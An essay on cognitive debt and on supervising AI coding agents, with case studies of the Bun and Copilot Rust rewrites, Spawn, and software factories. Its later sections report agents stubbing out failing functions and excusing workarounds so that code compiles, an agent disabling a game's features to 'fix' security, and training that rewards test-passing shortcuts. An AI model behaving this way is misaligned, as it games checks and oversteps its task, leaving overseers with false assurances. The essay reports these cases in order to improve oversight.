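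Litt and Haldar disagree less than they first appear to. Litt doesn't ask anyone to memorise every line, and Haldar agrees that losing the theory of a system is dangerous. People can safely stop looking at a layer only if they can rely on it, as they can on a compiler. Haldar concedes that most agent-written code isn't that reliable yet, though he thinks some kinds of app are. A team can bring a module closer to that standard by giving it a narrow job and strong tests. If the tests make it very likely that the refund code pays back what the customer paid, a developer working on the product pages can forget how it does so, but the developer responsible for refunds still needs to understand it.

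The mortgage comparison is also imperfect because a bank tells borrowers what they owe, while a team may not know how much understanding it has lost. *Comprehension Debt* (Osmani, 2026) notes that teams usually take on technical debt knowingly but lose understanding gradually, over hundreds of reviews in which the code looked fine. A team that deliberately gives up some understanding needs a way to check how much.

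### How far the comparison with a human team goes

People who lead large projects have long managed without reading everything. In *15+ years of working with coding agents*, Ayende Rahien recalls that he could no longer follow every line of RavenDB, a database he started, once it had somewhere between five and ten full-time developers. He was frustrated when others took days over jobs he felt should take two hours. Then, within a month or two, the teams finished so many features that he realized he could never have built them all himself. He now works with Claude in much the same way, writing the high-level design and reviewing the result.

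Nobody has to understand all of a large system. Storey (2026), in *From Technical Debt to Cognitive and Intent Debt*, asks only that a team share enough understanding to change the system safely. Rahien points out that agents even have an advantage over colleagues, because an agent's code arrives while the supervisor still has the problem in mind, rather than days after the discussion, as a colleague's may.

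However, Rahien's developers understood the parts he no longer did, and he could ask them about their decisions months later. An agent's working knowledge disappears when the session ends. A new session can read the code, but if nobody wrote down the reason for a decision, the model can only guess. *Cognitive Debt in the GenAI Era* (Tavantzis, Trinkenreich and colleagues, 2026) quotes a practitioner who warns that the model may "invent a confident-sounding reason".

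Rahien had also written most of RavenDB before he stepped back, so he could see when a new piece didn't fit. Someone who has agents build a system from the first day lacks that knowledge. A supervisor can forget details, as a project lead does, but should remember the purpose of each important part and the reasons behind it, because there may be no colleague who does.

### A self-check on the refund code

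Lin, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that current approaches to overseeing AI don't define what people must still understand, and propose a minimum called the Cognitive Integrity Threshold. For a single module, a supervisor can use a more practical test and answer four questions without asking the agent or opening the code:

1. What is this part for, and why does it work this way?
2. What would a given change break?
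3. If something went wrong, where would the fault lie?
4. How can the team get back to a working state?

Suppose an agent has finished the shop's new refund code, which works like this:

```
look up what the customer paid for the order
ask the payment company to send that amount back
if no answer comes within 10 seconds, ask again
mark the order as refunded
```

A good answer to the first question is that the refund code uses the payment record because customers who ordered before the discount fix paid 70 euros, and the current formula would give them 72. A developer who knows this won't let an agent simplify the code by recalculating the amount. "It handles refunds" is a poor answer because it leaves out the reason for using the payment record.

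For the second question, the developer picks a change that the owner might request, such as gift cards. A customer could then pay for a 72-euro order with a 50-euro gift card and 22 euros from a bank card. The developer predicts that the code will try to charge all 72 euros to the bank card and that the payment company will refuse. An agent can make the change in a test copy to check the prediction. If it is wrong, the developer learns what they misunderstood.

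If a customer received the same refund twice, someone who knows the code would look first at the third line. The payment company may have sent the money but answered late, so a second request triggered another payment. The usual protection is to give both requests the same reference number so the payment company can recognise the repeat. A developer who would start with the discount formula isn't ready to repair this module in a hurry.

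Until someone repairs the code, it is safer to switch off automatic refunds and have staff make them by hand than to restore the previous version from Git. The previous version recalculated refunds and would pay the wrong amount on older orders. The developer also needs to know how to list every refund made since the change went live, because Git can't reverse payments.

Answering the questions in writing and checking the answers might take 20 minutes. Writing matters because people can feel they understand something when they don't. Storey cites research by Shaw and Nave in which people who accepted AI answers with little scrutiny became more confident even when the AI was wrong.

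Few modules need that much time. One practitioner in the review by Tavantzis and colleagues says a person should keep especially strong ownership of login, payments, data deletion and changes to the database structure. For the wish-list prototype, it is enough to answer the fourth question, and the answer is to delete the prototype.

### Methods and the failures they prevent

A developer who can't answer one of the questions has several ways to catch up, but the evidence for them is mostly testimony. Tavantzis and colleagues reviewed 76 sources from February 2025 to September 2026, mostly articles by practitioners, and concluded that researchers still need to evaluate the practices. The times in the table are rough estimates for a change the size of the login limit.

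| Method | Time | Failure it helps prevent | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation before the diff | 10 minutes | Reading a change without knowing what was there before | Testimony; an experiment with a chat assistant found no benefit |
| Quiz, or explaining the code in one's own words | 15 minutes | Believing that one understands the code | One experiment with novices found a large benefit |
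| Interactive model | 30 minutes | Misjudging behaviour that depends on timing or order | Testimony |
| Reading along | As long as the run | Losing track of how the parts connect | One small experiment with mixed results |
| Writing the hardest part by hand | An hour or more | Being unable to judge or repair the core logic | Indirect, from experiments on comprehension |
| Recording decisions | 10 minutes | Reversing a decision whose reason nobody remembers | Testimony |

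### Explanations before the diff

Litt has an agent write an explanation of each change, which he reads before the diff. It starts with background on the part of the system that the change affects. It then gives the goal and the main idea, sometimes with an interactive figure, before walking through the code in a sensible order with comments in between. For the refund code, the explanation would begin with the old discount rule and the customers who paid under it. Willison passes on a similar trick from Nathan Baschez, which is to ask for two versions of a plan, a technical one for the agent and an entertaining essay for the human.

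People may read the explanation and skip the code. White, Rose and colleagues (2026), in *Feeling Easier, Working Harder*, had 20 students read six Java programs of about 30 to 70 lines, with a Gemini chat available for three of the programs. The students then answered questions about each program without AI. To measure mental effort, the researchers also had them press a button whenever a small motor on their shoulder or arm vibrated.

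The students reacted 11.2% more slowly when they had the chat, a sign of greater effort, although they didn't rate the work as more demanding. They didn't answer the questions any better with it. Some said they had skimmed the code or read the AI's explanation instead.

Scores were close to the maximum either way, which left little room for improvement, and programs this short hardly need an explanation. The experiment is therefore weak evidence against Litt's method, which he uses for larger changes and combines with reading the diff. But it suggests that explanations take effort that readers don't notice.

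### Quizzes and explaining the code

Litt's explanations end with a five-question quiz about the change. He doesn't send code to colleagues until he can pass the quiz, and he applies the same rule when he reviews their code. He calls the quiz a "speed regulator" because it slows the work to a pace at which he still understands it.

The best evidence for this kind of rule comes from *Mitigating "Epistemic Debt" in Generative AI-Scaffolded Novice Programming using Metacognitive Scripts* (Sankaranarayanan, 2026), an experiment with 78 students and recent graduates of coding courses who knew some JavaScript. Each spent up to 90 minutes building a web application for choosing university courses. One group worked without AI, one used an AI assistant freely, and one used the same assistant with an "explanation gate", which required them to explain why AI-written code worked before they could add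 it. A second model graded each explanation and replied with guiding questions if it was too shallow. People needed 2.4 attempts on average to pass.

Then everyone lost access to AI, and the experimenter planted a fault in their code. The application now showed a course as booked without waiting for the server to confirm it, so the course could vanish when the user reloaded the page. Participants had 30 minutes to find and fix the fault.

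| Group of 26 | Average building time | Score for the finished application | Fixed the fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 88 minutes | 65% | 69% |
| AI, used freely | 48 minutes | 92% | 23% |
| AI with explanation gate | 65 minutes | 89% | 62% |

The gate took a median of about 14 minutes, and the success rate with it was more than two and a half times as high. The six people who fixed the fault after using AI freely had mostly done something similar unprompted, asking the assistant for explanations 4.2 times on average, compared with 0.4 times for those who failed.

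The result probably overstates what a supervisor would gain. The gate's questions covered how the code handled "state updates" (changes to the information the application keeps), and the planted fault was in one of these updates. The benefit might have been smaller for a fault elsewhere. People also repaired the code right after building it, so nobody knows whether the advantage would last a month. Sankaranarayanan acknowledges that the delay itself may have helped and that experts might find the gate a mere nuisance, as 72% of its users did at first.

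A quiz written by the agent has a related weakness, because it covers what the model rates as important. The developer can add a question from the self-check, such as what would happen if the payment company's response arrived late.

### Interactive models and reading along

Some behaviour is hard to understand from text. While writing an interpreter for Prolog, a logic programming language, Litt struggled to picture what his program was doing, so he and an agent built a debugger that let him move back and forth through each step. He did the debugging himself because handing it to the agent would have taught him nothing. Another time, Claude wrote a script to move his website to a framework he didn't know, and he could only say that it looked about right. He had Claude turn the move into a sort of video game where he clicked through the steps and watched the old and new sites side by side.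 He says this gave him about the same understanding as doing the work by hand, in much less time.

The shop's developer could ask for a page that sends up to 200 password guesses at once and shows when each server reads and updates the count. The fault that lets simultaneous guesses through would be visible within seconds. The page should run the shop's real login code, because a simplified imitation written by the agent may not contain the fault.

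Reading along means following the agent's edits as they happen. *Vibe-GUIDE* (Chou, Choudhuri and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that makes this easier with a live map of a project's main parts. Each part blinks while the agent works on it and stays highlighted if the agent has changed it. Sixteen developers had an agent make three successive additions to a text-formatting program, half of them with the map and half with only a chat.

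All the code passed its tests, but when asked about the features they had just added, developers scored a median of 6.0 out of 16 points with the map and 5.5 without it. The groups differed more in how much of their score came from knowing how parts relate. Those with the map earned 37 of their group's 44 points that way and 7 for knowing where code is, while the others earned 27 and 17. Knowing how parts relate is more useful to a supervisor, because a search finds code in seconds. With eight people per group, the difference in what they knew could be due to chance. The evidence that the map helped people keep their pace is firmer. Developers without it took a median of 4.5 minutes longer on the later tasks than on the first, while those with it took 0.4 minutes longer.

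Reading along with an agent takes the whole run and leaves no time to supervise another, so it makes most sense for the first run on an important module. *Beyond the 'Diff'* (2026) proposes checking whether reading along worked by asking the reviewer to reconstruct the agent's main steps afterwards and identify any that it had no permission to take. This check has not been tested in a trial.

### Writing the hardest parts by hand

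Mario Zechner, who created the agent framework Pi, advises people to write by hand the parts that give a system its overall shape, such as its architecture. Willison agrees that developers need to slow down but isn't convinced that they need to type the code themselves. The novices' results give his doubt some support, since the group that explained AI-written code fixed the fault almost as often as the group that wrote everything themselves. But in the comprehension experiments, people generally knew their own code better.

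An easier version is to write only the names, inputs and outputs of the main functions and let the agent write the code inside them. Writing a specification can also teach the design. Some practitioners in the review by Tavantzis and colleagues have the agent suggest code and then type it in themselves. This forces them to look at every line, though they can still copy a line without thinking about it.

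The developer could write the four central steps of the refund code, because they contain the decisions particular to this shop. An agent could write the connection to the payment company's system, which follows the company's manual, where anyone can look it up later.

### Recording decisions with their reasons

Code shows what a program does but often not why, and even less what the team considered and rejected. Many teams keep short notes called architecture decision records for this purpose. One for the refund code could be four lines long:

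```
DECISION    Refund the amount in the payment record.
WHY         Orders from before the discount fix used another formula.
REJECTED    Recalculating the price: pays 72 euros back on a 70-euro order.
REVISIT IF  Customers can pay for one order in two ways.
```

Storey advises writing such notes when the team makes the decision, because the reason may be impossible to recover later. This advice is hard to follow. In *Cognitive Tours*, Storey (2026) describes a tool she built to preserve this kind of knowledge by linking goals, decisions, code and tests. In one evening of AI-assisted work on the tool, she made more than 20 commits and recorded none of the decisions.

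The next day, Storey had an agent compare the commits with her records. The first item on its list was a new design decision that contradicted a record still marked as accepted. A new colleague would have learned from that record the opposite of what the code did. Some days later, Storey wrote the missing record in response to the agent's questions. She found this tedious, but it helped her pick up the work again after some weeks away. She does not yet claim that the tool reduces cognitive debt in general.

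Her experience suggests having the agent look for unrecorded decisions, which is dull work that people skip, and having a person supply the reasons. If the agent also wrote the reasons, the team would have tidy records but might know no more than before.

### Regular practice without an agent

Some practitioners recommend coding without AI from time to time. The classic argument for this comes from Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 paper *The Ironies of Automation*, which Haldar discusses. Bainbridge studied factories where people watched machines do most of the work. Automation took over the easy, regular tasks and left people with rare emergencies, which they had less and less practice handling. A developer who hasn't debugged anything by hand for a year may face the same problem when an agent fails to fix a fault in the refund code.

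The case against practising manual coding is that it takes time and may train the wrong skill. Few programmers practise writing machine instructions in case their compiler fails, and if agents become as dependable as compilers, practising ordinary coding may seem just as odd. General skill also doesn't guarantee knowledge of a particular system. Grigorev taught Terraform and still approved the command that deleted his database, because he had missed a recent change. There is little direct evidence either way. The novices who worked without AI did well at repair, but they had just built the application they were repairing, so their success doesn't show that a weekly hour of manual coding would help.

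A monthly drill would be a better use of the time. An agent plants a fault in a test copy of an important module, and a developer has an hour to find it and restore the system without AI. The developer practices the skills needed in an emergency, on the system where it would happen. The drill also tests the third and fourth questions of the self-check more reliably than a written answer can.

### Shared understanding in a team

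Every developer in a team may understand their own changes while nobody understands the whole system. Ronacher (2026), in *The Tower Keeps Rising*, compares this to the Tower of Babel, whose builders lost their common language. Developers used to ask questions before changing a colleague's code, and sometimes both found that they had to work out again why the system was built as it was. Now one developer can have an agent add a login method while another has the database rebuilt, and nothing forces them to talk. The builders in the Bible stopped, but a software team can carry on for a long time after its shared understanding has collapsed, because nothing breaks immediately.

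In the shop, one developer might have an agent store product prices for ten minutes at a time so that pages load faster. Another might have an agent build a page where staff can end a discount at once. Both changes are sensible and pass their tests, but together they can keep a discount showing for up to ten minutes after staff end it. Neither developer knows enough to guess why.

A five-minute talk about both plans would have prevented this. Loy (2026) observes that engineers increasingly discuss designs with their agents instead of with their colleagues, so a team may have to arrange such talks deliberately. At Notion, agents put their technical plans on shared pages where colleagues can comment before any code exists.

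Storey suggests that at least one person should fully understand each AI-generated change before it ships. A company that merges thousands of changes a day can't follow this rule for all of them. Even where a team can, that person may leave or be on holiday when the refunds fail. The few modules that matter most are safer with two people who can pass the self-check. Storey also recommends walkthroughs in which developers explain code they didn't write, which quickly shows what they don't know.

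### Noticing and repaying cognitive debt

Cognitive debt doesn't appear in the usual statistics. Osmani notes that a team's speed, test coverage and number of pull requests can all look excellent while its understanding declines. The signs that Storey lists are mostly things people do or feel:

- Developers hesitate to change a part of the system because they don't know what will happen.
- A change has effects that its author didn't expect.
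- Newcomers take a long time to become useful, even though documentation exists.
- Team members lose track of who knows what and ask an AI instead.
- Only one person understands an important part, and the others worry that this person will leave.

Unexpected effects are probably the most useful sign, because a team can count them. The other signs are easier to confuse with ordinary caution or a difficult codebase. Practitioners also suggest tracking how long the team takes to recover from failures, but recovery times can rise for other reasons, such as harder faults. By the time they rise, the lack of understanding has already done damage.

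A team can also audit itself every quarter, as Tavantzis and colleagues suggest in their review, by listing the files that change most often, marking those that AI wrote, and checking whether two engineers can explain each one. They advise against using the results to judge individuals, because that would give engineers a reason to hide what they don't know.

Martin Fowler, who writes about software design, thinks teams must eventually repay cognitive debt, and Storey agrees. That seems too strong for short-lived code, such as the wish-list prototype. Teams should first repay the debt on important code that changes often and that nobody can explain.

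Teams can regain understanding by reviewing what went wrong after a failure and by restructuring the code, which is hard to do without understanding it. Since code now takes little effort to produce, Storey also suggests having an agent rebuild a feature with different tests or a different design. By comparing the two versions, the team can learn which details were deliberate and which were accidental.

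Some of Storey's readers replied that good engineering habits would prevent the problem. She agrees in principle, but points out that AI has made it much easier to add code than to understand it, so even disciplined teams have to set aside time to understand it. For the refund code, two developers might spend an hour following one real refund from the customer's request to the payment company's reply. They would note each step that surprised them, then write the decision record that nobody wrote at the time.

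## Supervising projects too large for anyone to read

*Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes a change too large for anyone to read. In May 2026, Jarred Sumner merged a change that added 1,009,272 lines to Bun, a program that runs JavaScript outside a web browser. Agents had written the lines in 11 days. One person reviewing them at the 500 lines an hour that Cohen recommends would need about 2,000 hours, roughly a working year.

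Bun has more than 22 million downloads a month, and Claude Code runs on it. Sumner wrote the first version himself in the programming language Zig. Anthropic bought Bun in December 2025, so he works for the company that made the model he used, a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5.

He wanted to move Bun from the Zig language to Rust because of memory faults. In Zig, the programmer has to release each piece of memory when the program no longer needs it. If they forget, the program uses more and more memory, and if they release the same piece twice, the program may crash. Rust releases most memory automatically, and its compiler rejects many of the remaining mistakes before the program can run.

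Programmers have long considered such rewrites a bad idea. In 2000, Joel Spolsky called rewriting from scratch the "single worst strategic mistake" a software company can make (Engineer's Codex, 2026, *The Codebase Rewrite is Back*). Sumner estimates that doing this rewrite by hand would have taken three engineers a year, with no time for new features or bug fixes. The agents' work cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's list prices.

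### From three files to a million lines

The Zig version had 535,496 lines, not counting comments, in 1,448 files. Sumner decided to translate all of it at once and to keep the structure of the old program, so that every new file had an old one to compare it with. The work then went through six steps:

1. Sumner spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to express Zig's patterns in Rust, and Claude wrote the results into a guide. Other agents worked out how long each piece of data had to stay in memory and listed the answers in a table. Sumner read both documents.
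2. Agents translated just three files as a trial.
3. Agents translated all 1,448 files, at up to 1,300 lines a minute. None of the code worked yet.
4. The compiler reported about 16,000 errors, which agents divided among themselves and fixed.
5. Agents got the program to start, then worked through the failing tests.
6. When every test passed on all six combinations of operating system and processor, Sumner tried some commands himself and merged the change.

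About 50 workflows ran these steps. A workflow here is a script that hands tasks to agents and passes on their results. In outline, the one for step 3 was:

```
for each Zig file:
    one agent translates it, following the guide and the table
    two agents look for reasons why the translation is wrong
    a fourth agent applies their corrections
```

The two critics did what Sumner calls adversarial review. They saw only the diff, without the translator's reasoning, and were told to assume the code was wrong. In one case, the new code freed some memory it had already handed to a library, which would free it again a moment later. The code compiled and looked plausible, but a reviewer caught the error.

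### Correcting the workflow instead of the code

Sumner spent most of the 11 days reading the workflows' output. When he found a fault, he usually had Claude change the workflow rather than the code.

The first fault appeared about two minutes into the full translation, when agents sharing a folder disrupted each other by running Git commands that set aside or discard uncommitted work. Sumner had Claude add an instruction banning these commands, then split the work among four folders with 16 agents each. One person can usually supervise only a handful of agents, but Sumner was supervising the workflows and didn't have to follow 64 conversations.

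Later Sumner asked for code that compiled, and some agents removed errors by replacing the functions that caused them with empty ones. They also wrote long comments to excuse their workarounds. He told the reviewing agents to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of justification, and both behaviors stopped within a few hours.

Changing the workflow did more than repairing one of those functions by hand would have, because the change affected every file the agents still had to process, and they could go over the finished ones again. But the supervisor has to see the fault first, and a sample is likely to show only common faults. If a mistake affects 5% of the 1,448 files, someone who reads 60 files chosen at random has about a 95% chance of finding it. If it affects a single file, the chance is about 4%. Both figures assume that the reader recognises the mistake on sight, which Sumner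 could often do because he knew the original.

Some of Bun's tests start around 10,000 processes or write gigabytes to disk. Asking agents to be careful with these tests wasn't enough, so Sumner used the operating system to cap their memory and processor time. The machine still crashed several times.

### Tests as a substitute for reading

Tests had to catch rare faults. A conformance suite is a set of automated tests, independent of the new code, that defines correct behaviour. Bun already had one because its developers had written its tests in TypeScript, a variant of JavaScript that Bun runs, so the same tests could run against both the Zig and Rust versions. Willison considers this crucial to the project's success.

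The suite is unusually large, with 60,624 tests on Linux that make nearly 1.4 million comparisons. After the first run on the project's test servers, 972 test files contained failures, and two days later that number had fallen to 23.

The test suite's independence matters as much as its size. The agents that translated Bun couldn't build the same misunderstanding into the code and the tests, because the tests existed before they started. They could still have skipped or deleted tests that the code failed, but Sumner checked that the tests were running and reports that the agents didn't skip or delete any.

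A conformance suite can also require behavior that was only an accident of the old version. One of Bun's tests loaded a settings file with 25,000 levels of nesting and expected an error, because the old version ran out of the memory available for reading it. The Rust version needed less memory and read the file successfully, so the test failed. In such cases, someone has to decide whether the test describes a requirement or only an old limitation.

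### After the merge

By July 2026, Sumner knew of 19 regressions, things that had worked in the Zig version but later broke, and the team had fixed all of them. Two of them show what tests and reading the code can each miss.

One concerned a check meant to catch mistakes by Bun's developers. In Zig, the line with this check also added a file to a list. Rust leaves such checks out of the published version of a program, so the step that added the file disappeared too, and some web developers had to reload the page to see their edits. The version used for development worked correctly. The Zig and Rust lines look almost the same, so a reviewer comparing them could easily have approved the translation.

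In the other, an agent had entered 64 as a temporary value where the old code used 2,048. This lowered the number of long file names Bun could store from 8.4 million to about 270,000, which some real projects exceeded. A test would have needed an enormous project to reveal the fault. But the number was labeled a "stand-in" in a comment above it, so a careful reader or someone searching the code for such words would have seen it.

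After the merge, the team kept looking for problems. They put the code through 11 rounds of automated security review, and a program now feeds random input to the parts of Bun that read files. After 100 billion attempts, this testing had led to about 15 fixes, which people reviewed.

Ordinary use also provides evidence. Claude Code has run on the Rust version since 17 June, and Sumner writes that "barely anyone noticed". Willison searched his copy of Claude Code in July and found the names of 563 Rust files. In one test, after 2,000 successive builds of a project, the old version was using 6,745 MB of memory and the new one 609 MB. But the new Bun was still only a preview in July, and Claude Code probably uses only some of its features. The count of 19 could have risen since.

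The port left much of the team's knowledge intact. Sumner finds the new code very similar to the old, so someone who knew where a feature was in Zig can find it in Rust. This matters when the agent is unavailable. Gergely Orosz mentions in *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* that US export controls had made Fable unavailable for a time.

### GitHub's rebuild in stages

GitHub more gradually rebuilt a program of similar size, the Copilot runtime, which is the program around the language model in its coding agent. Jovanović (2026), in *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration*, reports that agents moved it from TypeScript to more than 800,000 lines of Rust in about 14.5 weeks, for roughly $120,000. In GitHub's own measurements, the Rust version ran at least three times as fast.

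Stephen Toub drove GitHub's rewrite of the Copilot runtime in Rust. Colleagues reviewed the work and built the parts that connect the runtime to other programs, though GitHub advertised the project as the work of "one engineer and a team of agents". In *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot*, Toub (2026) says a rewrite of this size wasn't affordable before agents. Jovanović points out that even with several reviewers, no human read all of the new code.

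GitHub's approach differed from Bun's mainly in replacing the runtime piece by piece. According to InfoQ's *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (2026), the team made 128 pull requests and kept releasing new versions throughout, with old and new code working together. If those pull requests contained all the code, the average one had over 6,000 lines and would still take more than 12 hours to read carefully. But the team could try each piece in a working product before the next arrived, and a new fault probably came from a recent piece. By late August, the command-line version of Copilot was running on Rust, with its terminal interface still in TypeScript (GitHub, 2026).

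Sumner rejected this approach for Bun because old and new code can work together only through temporary connecting code that somebody later has to remove. His choice was reasonable because Bun's test suite could check the whole program at once. A team with weaker tests has more reason to go in stages, since it relies on users and colleagues to notice what the tests miss.

The two successes are also weak evidence about projects without these advantages. *Migrating Legacy Like a North Star Engineer* discusses a Microsoft job advertisement with the goal of "1 engineer, 1 month, 1 million lines of code". It calls the idea that a few engineers can modernise a multi-million-line system in months "dangerously naive". Sumner did meet the advertised numbers, but he had written the original program and had over a million automated comparisons to test the new one. Many companies with old software have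 lost the people who wrote it and never had such tests.

### Spawn, a game with no fixed target

Both ports had an old program to imitate, but Spawn, an online game in which players change the world by instructing an in-game agent called Savi, does not. Nobody can write a complete test suite for it because its makers are still finding out what players want. Spawn's *Games Made with Words* puts the team at under ten people. Willison quotes Spawn's founder, Jacob Sansbury, as saying it spends over $3 million a month on AI, about 30 times what it spends on salaries.

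Spawn's agents get much of their direction from the running game. About 60% of their work starts with an error, an oddity in the logs, a feature request or a bug report from Savi. An agent sorts Savi's reports into real faults, things to leave alone, and design questions that need a decision. Most of the reports lead to changes that reach the player within an hour.

The agents release new code hourly, and the team treats an hour without a release as its most severe kind of incident. Small releases make faults easier to trace, because only an hour's changes can be responsible. The team can undo a bad change in 30 seconds without affecting the rest of the game, and it breaks things on purpose to check that recovery works.

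The 30-second rollback begins only after someone or something detects the fault. If a monitor takes ten minutes to raise an alarm, halving the rollback time saves players 15 seconds out of ten and a half minutes. If no monitor measures what broke, the faulty change may stay in place for months.

GPT-6 Astra secured Spawn by switching its features off, marking each one to be turned on again after the security fixes. This shows how much depends on what the team measures. Willison doesn't mention how the team found out, but we can work out which checks would have helped.

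| Check | Would it notice that the features were off? |
|---|---|
| A repeat of the security review | It might report success, since attackers can't reach a feature that is off |
| Error logs | Possibly not, because code that never runs produces no errors |
| Automated tests that use each feature | Yes, unless the agent changed the tests |
| Figures on what players do | Yes, soon after release |
| Someone playing the game | Yes, within a minute |

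Rolling back would restore the vulnerabilities along with the features. Astra's first step made sense. A shop with a faulty refund system should switch off automatic refunds until the system is repaired. But the shop's staff know that customers must still get their money, while Astra had apparently not been told that players must still be able to play.

Willison finds this way of working surprisingly effective for a game but has trouble imagining it for projects where mistakes matter more. A rollback can repair a broken castle for the next player, but it can't undo a password leak.

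### Software factories and Horthy's criticism

Some developers want to stop reading code altogether. The software company StrongDM has built what it calls a software factory, in which people supply specifications and scenarios, and agents write and test the code until it satisfies them. Humans must not write or review the code. StrongDM also says that a team spending less than $1,000 a day on AI per engineer has room for improvement.

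Advocates of such a factory argue that human review has become the slowest step. A team that stops reading code can put that effort into tests, monitoring and careful releases, which also protect every later change.

In *Why Software Factories Fail*, a talk at a conference for AI engineers, Dex Horthy (2026) argues that leaving agents' code unread works only for a while. His company, HumanLayer, stopped reading its agents' code in July 2025. Eventually a fault appeared that the agents couldn't fix, however carefully the developers described it. Someone had to work through code that nobody had looked at for three months, while the site was down and users were angry.

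Horthy blames the way developers train the models. In a typical exercise, a model tries to fix a real bug from an open-source project, such as a crash caused by a missing value. An evaluation program discards any changes the model made to the tests, adds hidden tests, and gives a reward only if every test passes. Training then makes the rewarded behaviour more likely.

During training, a clumsy repair earns the same reward as a good one. The harm from bad design shows up months later, when a change in one part of the program breaks three others, and it is hard to trace the damage to one decision and adjust the reward. Models therefore learn shortcuts that get tests to pass, such as catching an error that the program should never have produced. Better instructions and more reviewing agents can help somewhat, but Horthy doubts that they can make up for what training left out. He says a model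 that could recognize good code would probably write it in the first place.

The last point is too strong. Sumner's reviewers found many faults in code that another copy of the same model had written, because they had a different task and hadn't seen the reasoning behind the code. They also rejected poor workarounds once he gave them a rule for recognising them. This suggests that models can enforce a design standard that someone has stated. It doesn't show that they would have chosen a good design themselves, since the agents took Bun's structure from the Zig version.

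Horthy admits he can't prove his broader claim, because no good benchmark measures whether a model keeps a program maintainable over time. He cites a report by the company Faros AI on 22,000 developers, in which heavy AI use was associated with 54% more bugs per developer, but teams that adopted AI heavily may have differed in other ways. His own failure involved mid-2025 agents, which were much weaker than today's, and HumanLayer sells tools for the kind of planning he recommends. Still, the explanation is plausible, and three months of a factory working well would not refute it.

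Horthy's remedy is to go back to reading the code, but to settle more of the design beforehand. The team first agrees on the behaviour it wants and how the main parts fit together. It then looks at data types, function inputs and outputs, and which functions call which, and finally decides what order to build in. He estimates that half an hour of this planning saves hours of review. The time saved makes it feasible to read every line of ordinary changes, but it wouldn't have made it feasible to read a million lines in 11 days.

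### What each substitute leaves unprotected

Each of these projects relied on a different mixture of substitutes for reading.

| Substitute | Main example | What it protects | What happens without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent tests | Bun's test suite | Behaviour that someone has specified | Agents can repeat one misunderstanding in the code and its tests |
| Reference implementation, an existing program to compare with | The old Bun | Behaviour that has no test, if someone tries the right input | People have to decide every unclear case |
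| Fast rollback | Spawn | Users, once someone notices a fault | A fault lasts until someone can repair it |
| Observation of the running system | Spawn's logs and bug reports | Against faults that appear only in real use | Nobody knows when to roll back |

Automating the comparison makes a reference implementation more useful. *Rewriting Scientific Software with Agents* (Turner, 2026) describes an add-on for Claude Code that runs the old and new programs on identical inputs and generates more unusual cases. It also deliberately adds faults to the code to check whether the tests catch them. Such a comparison might have found another of Bun's regressions, in which the new version crashed on a certain kind of text with an odd number of bytes, while the old version ignored the last byte.

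But a reference also preserves old mistakes. The shop's old refund code recalculated the amount, so a comparison with it would report the corrected version as faulty.

None of the four substitutes directly protects design quality. A program can pass its tests, match its predecessor and run without errors while each change becomes harder to make. The ports largely avoided this problem by inheriting a design that people already knew. In a new product, a supervisor who can't read the code can still review its structure. The Rust version of Bun has about 100 separate parts, and a person can study a list of them and their connections in an afternoon. The team can also track how many parts an ordinary small change touches. If that number keeps rising, the design is probably getting worse.

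Unwritten requirements are harder to protect because nobody knows what to look for. In *Brownfield Agentic Engineering*, Osmani (2026) warns that an old system's code no longer fully describes how the system behaves. Other teams depend on things it happens to do, and some knowledge of it exists only in people's heads.

Suppose agents rebuild the whole shop. Every month, the bookkeeper downloads a list of orders and pastes it into a spreadsheet that reads the refund from the sixth column. No test checks this. The new shop puts the refund in the seventh column, which the spreadsheet reads as the delivery charge, and no error appears in any log. A comparison with the old shop would reveal the difference only if it included the list and nobody dismissed the new column order as harmless. The surest protection is to ask everyone who uses the shop's output what they do with it, and to let the bookkeeper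 try one month's list from the new shop before the old one is shut down.
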